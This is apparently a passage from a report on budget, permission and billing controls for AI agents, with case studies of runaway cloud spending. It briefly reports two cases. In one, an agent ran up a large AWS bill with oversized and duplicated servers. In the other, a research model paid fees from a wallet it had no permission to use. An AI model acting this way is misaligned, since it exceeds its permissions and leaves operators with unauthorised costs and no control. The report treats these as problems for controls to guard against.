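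| Invoice for 200 calls | $12.40, within 1% | $12.40 | $12.71 | Fail |

In the third row, the agent had used 10,000 tokens before it stopped, so eight calls from its program would bring the total to 18,000. The ledger recorded six calls and then closed, but the gateway kept accepting the job's credential and the program made all 20. A tester who read only the ledger would have passed this system. To fix this, the gateway must cancel the credential before the ledger closes.

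The invoice was 2.5% higher than the ledger. Both records listed 200 calls, so nothing had bypassed the gateway. The difference came from three cancelled calls that the ledger had settled at zero. Keeping the full reservation for cancelled calls would fix this.

Before trusting passing results, the tester should break the software on purpose and check that the tests fail. Removing the lock should make the first test fail, and adding a refund after a timeout should make the fourth fail. The tester should also rerun the tests whenever the harness, model or price list changes. Khan advises operators to record which version of a provider's tokenizer they used to calibrate their cost estimates.

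### The DN42 network scan

An account that passes all these tests can still miss spending on resources it doesn't count. In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a cloud bill of $6,531.30, none of which a token ledger would have recorded. Its operator, who used the name JertLinc, had asked it to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology of the internet's backbone. The most complete report is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by Lan Tian (2026), a DN42 participant.

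On May 9, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it on the network. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided that the scan needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. The bill came to more than $6,000, although community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

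The operator said the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template, a file listing the servers and services to create. Each deployment added another copy of everything in the file. The operator noticed only when charges appeared on a credit card, then shut down the agent after about a day and asked DN42's mailing list for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but promised to restart with a restricted AWS key and a limit on scanning speed.

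Kelly points out that outsiders can't easily check the original messages, so the story depends on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's statements. We don't know whether the operator had set up any AWS alerts, so the case shows that nothing stopped the spending in time, but not that a particular control failed.

A token budget would have done little to prevent the bill, because a command to deploy a template is equally short whether the template creates one server or fifty. A limit of one deployment would have prevented the duplicates, but not the choice of oversized servers.

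An alert based on AWS's billing data might also have come late. AWS typically updates its budget information every 8 to 12 hours, according to documentation that Kelly cites. If the agent spent the $6,531 evenly over 24 hours, a 12-hour delay would have cost about $3,300.

Controls that act when an agent requests a server are faster. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account, with a policy that blocks large servers, and sending an alert whenever someone creates one. AWS logs such events within minutes. Kelly adds that quotas can cap the number of servers, but that neither quotas nor policies can account for what a job has already spent.

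A gateway in front of the cloud service could keep rented servers within the budget by reserving the cost of each one for the longest time it may run. If a server costs $2 an hour and may run for 24 hours, the gateway reserves $48. A $500 budget then covers ten servers, and the gateway refuses the eleventh. The gateway must also delete each server when its time is up, because a rented server keeps costing money after the agent stops.

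A credential's permissions also affect how large a bill can grow. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its keys and used them to run up $14,000 in charges for Claude models in one day. The agency's chatbot was designed for a small model and should have cost less than $100, but AWS had left every model available by default. Restricting the keys to the chatbot's model would have slowed the loss.

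### A checklist of uncounted work

Rented servers are one of several kinds of work that a tree-wide account can leave out.

| Work | Control that would count it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Programs on other machines | A supervisor on each machine that reports use under the job's root identifier | Use since the last report, if a machine fails |
| Scheduled jobs that start later | A scheduler that belongs to the harness and charges each run to the original job | Schedules that an outside service keeps |
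| Services billed to another account | A gateway that holds the keys to all paid services | Accounts that the operator doesn't know about |
| Requests to agents run by others | A maximum price for each request, which the gateway reserves in advance | The resources that those agents use |
| One task spread over several separately budgeted runs | A task budget that every run also counts against | Runs that nobody has linked to the task |

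A job on several machines can use a lot of processor time between reports. Ten machines with 16 cores each can use 160 core-minutes in one minute. The ledger can limit this by giving each machine an advance allowance for, say, ten minutes of work. The machine must renew the allowance to continue.

Scheduled work is easy to overlook because each run may be cheap. A nightly check that costs $2 adds up to $730 a year, although the job that created it may have closed its ledger on the first evening. The harness should require an end date and a maximum number of runs for each schedule. If it allows 30 runs of at most $2 each, it can set aside $60 when the agent creates the schedule. Alternatively, it can request a new budget when the original job closes.

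An agent can also spend from an account that the operator never meant it to use. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal OpenAI research model that paid test-network fees from a wallet it had no permission to use while working on a cryptocurrency trading app. The tokens had little real-world value, but the fees would not have appeared in a ledger of the job's own spending. Billing reports would help only if the operator knew which accounts to check. Keeping payment keys where agents can't reach them is a stronger control.

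When an agent asks another company's agent for help, the two operators keep separate ledgers. Zhu and Wang discuss AIP, a protocol for identifying agents and passing on their permissions. AIP can attach a dollar limit to an agent's credential but keeps no running total across credentials, so several outside agents can together charge more than remains in the job's budget. The sender's gateway can prevent this by reserving each credential's full limit before issuing the credential. For outside agents that charge nothing, the ledger can count requests instead of money.

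Splitting a task over several runs multiplies its budget if each run gets the full amount, as each session does in Anthropic's deployments. A shared task budget solves this if someone knows that the runs belong together, which can be hard to judge when different people started them for slightly different reasons. An extra limit on the system the runs affect doesn't depend on that judgement. For example, a live database could accept at most 20 changes a day from agents, no matter which runs make them.

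No checklist is complete, so the operator should also go through every bill the organisation receives, perhaps once a month, and match each charge to a job or a person. Suppose the bills for models and cloud services total $9,400, of which the ledgers account for $8,200 and employees' own use for $900. The remaining $300 went to work that no budget limited. The same review should list every credential stored on the agents' machines, because a credential that no job has used yet will not appear on any bill.

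### The objection that damage can be cheap

Even a complete account would measure cost, which is a poor guide to harm. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used roughly $100,000 worth of output and harmed nobody. By contrast, Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that one hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Researchers estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is less than $50 per company, well within the budget of many ordinary coding jobs.

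Models also get more done with a fixed budget as they improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. Each model was given eight open-ended problems and up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor per attempt. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in the models' coding ability did not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best expert attempt at each problem served as the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

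The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold, and a result that now takes 40 hours of computing would take 2.5 hours. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the growth could be anywhere from about 5-fold to 130-fold.

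This trend covers less than a year and comes from research problems with quick feedback, so it may not carry over to other kinds of work. The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' scores and ignoring computing time, it doubled every 14.6 months, which is growth of about 1.8 times a year. The faster trend matters most for harms that need only a fixed level of success, such as finding one serious flaw in a program. A limit that once stopped such a search before it succeeded might later leave plenty of time.

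Jaffe and Sherburn's 40-hour limit did not include the tokens that the models used to think about their experiments. The models could use any number of tokens within 120 hours of elapsed time, and some of the saving in computing may have come from more thinking. Agents may likewise use more tokens if an operator limits only processor time, so tokens need a limit too.

Falling prices loosen dollar budgets in the same way. Kelly cites a very rough estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a $100 budget left unchanged for a year would buy what cost $500 to $1,000 when it was set.

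### What a budget adds to permissions and review

A job can stay within budget and still do harm, but the budget limits how far a harmful job can spread and how long it can continue, even when nobody is watching. If each break-in in the hacking campaign cost about the same, a $500 limit would have ended it after about ten companies instead of more than 100, though ten break-ins would still be serious. Someone other than the hacker, such as the model provider, would have to set the limit, because people who intend harm will not restrict their own agents.

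Permissions and review can stop harmful actions that use too little of the budget for it to block them. For example, an agent repairing a failing online shop might be allowed to restart servers but not delete customer records, and need a person's approval to change the payment system. The budget limits the whole job to 20 changes, $50 and two hours. A wrong restart could still take the shop offline, because the permissions allow it and nobody reviews it. The budget can't prevent that first mistake, but it limits how many times the agent can repeat it.

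Operators can also limit the actions that matter directly, instead of relying on what those actions cost. Zhu and Wang's budgets can include units of risk, or the number of times an agent may disclose data to a particular recipient, alongside money and paid calls. An agent can't exchange one resource for another without separate permission, so the repair agent could not use an unspent $40 to make a 21st change. These limits don't loosen when prices fall, although a more capable model may do more with each change.

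Token and dollar limits need adjusting whenever the operator switches to a more efficient model. The operator can run a sample of familiar jobs on the new model and lower the limits to match. If jobs that used to need 400,000 tokens now need 100,000, an old limit of 500,000 would let a runaway agent use enough tokens for five jobs. Lowering the limit to 125,000 restores the original 25% margin.
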